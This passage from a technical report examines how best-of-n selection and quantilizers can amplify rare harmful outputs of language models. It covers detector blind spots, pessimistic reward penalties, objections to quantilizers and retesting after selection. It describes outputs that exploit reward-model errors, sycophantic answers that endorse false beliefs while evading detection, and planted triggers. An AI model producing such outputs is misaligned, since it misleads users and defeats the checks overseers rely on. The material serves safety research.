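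The correction can only penalise harmful outputs that the detector catches. If selection would make a harm 100 times as common and the detector misses a tenth of it, the missed part alone leaves the harm about ten times as common as it was before selection. Training also favours outputs that the detector misses. For sycophancy, these might be answers that endorse a false belief through their choice of facts. Shapira and colleagues say such answers are hard to tell from neutral ones.

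### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Pessimistic scoring lowers the reward of outputs unlike those on which the reward model is reliable, so it doesn't need a harm detector. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts activations badly on unusual answers, and the method subtracts the size of the error, times a chosen weight, from the reward.

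They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer questions from three sets: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions. The table shows accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
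| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, where accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% when the penalty made up 20% of the combined score, 80.2% at 60% and 81.0% at 80%. A predictor trained to match a random network instead of the reward model reached only 74.9% at best. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward altogether worked best, which reflects the quality of the reward model as much as that of the penalty.

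Some of the penalty's benefit seems to come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. That helps with mathematics problems, but the penalty may not catch a polite lie in the usual format, because such an answer looks familiar.

Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety tasks but have not tested it on them. Even if it does, adding a penalty does not lower the maximum amplification. Best-of-512 can still make a harmful behaviour almost 512 times as common if harmful answers look ordinary and score well.

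Pessimism can also discard good answers. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, find that it is too restrictive when high-scoring answers are rare, but necessary when many answers score near the maximum. Their method estimates which case applies to each prompt and adjusts the selection. It improved results in tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But it selects hardest when top scores are rare, so it would protect least against a rare harmful answer with a top score.

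*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach by training a model to improve chosen quantiles of its reward, such as the lowest-scoring outputs, instead of only the average. This suits harms that the reward model scores low. But improving the bottom 1% doesn't guarantee a reduction in a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, and harmful outputs that score well aren't in the bottom 1%.

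### Objections to quantilizers as a practical tool

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base policy. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, argues that nobody knows how to write down a reliably safe distribution of actions. The obvious substitute is a language model prompted for the plans of a good person, but the model may imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good.

Prompting is also a form of selection. Carey points out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a prompted language model acts like a quantilizer whose q is the chance that a person would have written that prompt. If people write such a prompt once in a million texts, a behaviour could be up to a million times as common after it as in human writing overall, so a guarantee relative to human writing offers very little protection.

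Prinster and colleagues partly answer this by allowing the base policy to be any existing policy whose risk the developer accepts, even if it isn't completely safe. Measuring the base rate with the real prompt also addresses Carey's point, because amplification then starts from that rate. This works for harms the developer has thought to measure, but not for planted triggers or acts nobody has listed.

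The essay also objects that safe settings improve performance little. At q = 0.1, a quantilizer does no better than an ordinary person on a good day. Trying to improve on that, by lowering q or by prompting for an extremely capable person, moves the quantilizer away from the behaviour that made it trustworthy. Sampling also takes more computation, which the essay concludes would probably be better used on a larger model.

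How much the amplification matters depends on how common success is compared with harm. If people succeed at a task with probability s and cause harm with probability p, a quantilizer with q = s can succeed every time, and its rate of harm is at most p/s.

| How often people succeed | Highest rate of harm, from a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
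| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Every time |

Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people often do well, and offer almost no protection on tasks at which people nearly always fail. One respondent to the essay similarly argues that the fair comparison is with systems that don't start from human behaviour at all, in cases where the training data are safe and light filtering is enough. The respondent also suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid repeated sampling.

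Another reply proposes adding the model's good outputs to its training data so that its typical output gradually improves. The essay's author doubts that this is safe, since many small improvements could still produce a dangerous model. The doubt is reasonable, because each round has a ceiling on how much it can amplify harmful behaviour, and these ceilings multiply over successive rounds.

*Embedded Agency* raises two further problems. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer that builds or improves other agents also has no particular reason to make them quantilizers.

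### Testing again after selection

Testing the selected policy takes fewer labels than measuring the base rate. By the 3/N rule, showing that the selected policy's harmful rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 outputs, all harmless, while showing that the base rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. With best-of-10, producing 3,000 selected outputs takes 30,000 draws, but only the selected outputs need labels. The sample has to be new, because testing on the same outputs the developer used to choose n is the mistake that Prinster and colleagues warn about.

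The developer should run the test with the same n, temperature and standing instructions as the real system, and repeat it after each increase in n. The methods for forecasting the most dangerous query also work on the selected policy.

Several results would show that an earlier estimate was wrong:

- The harmful share is above the ceiling. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, 1,000 answers from best-of-10 should contain at most one harmful answer on average, and five or more would turn up less than 0.4% of the time. Either the base rate was too low or the test prompts are riskier than the ones used to measure it. If a trained model stands in for best-of-n, it may also be a poor copy.
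- Harm rises with n on prompts where harmful answers have the lower average reward. A developer can check for this by repeating Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy test with the harm in question. Such a rise suggests that a few harmful answers score extremely well.
- Reward keeps rising while people's ratings of the answers level off or fall. The selection is then exploiting errors in the reward, and the scores used to estimate amplification are unreliable at that n.
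- The harmful answers are of a kind missing from the labelled examples. The estimated factor doesn't apply to them, and only the ceiling does.
- Accidents fall while risky acts become more common, which happens when the reward depends on luck.

A failed test also gives a better estimate of the base rate. Best-of-10 can multiply the base policy's rate of harmful answers by at most 10, so if 5 of 1,000 best-of-10 answers are harmful, the base rate on those prompts is probably at least 5 in 10,000. If the tolerated rate is 1 in 1,000, the ceiling then allows an n of at most 2.
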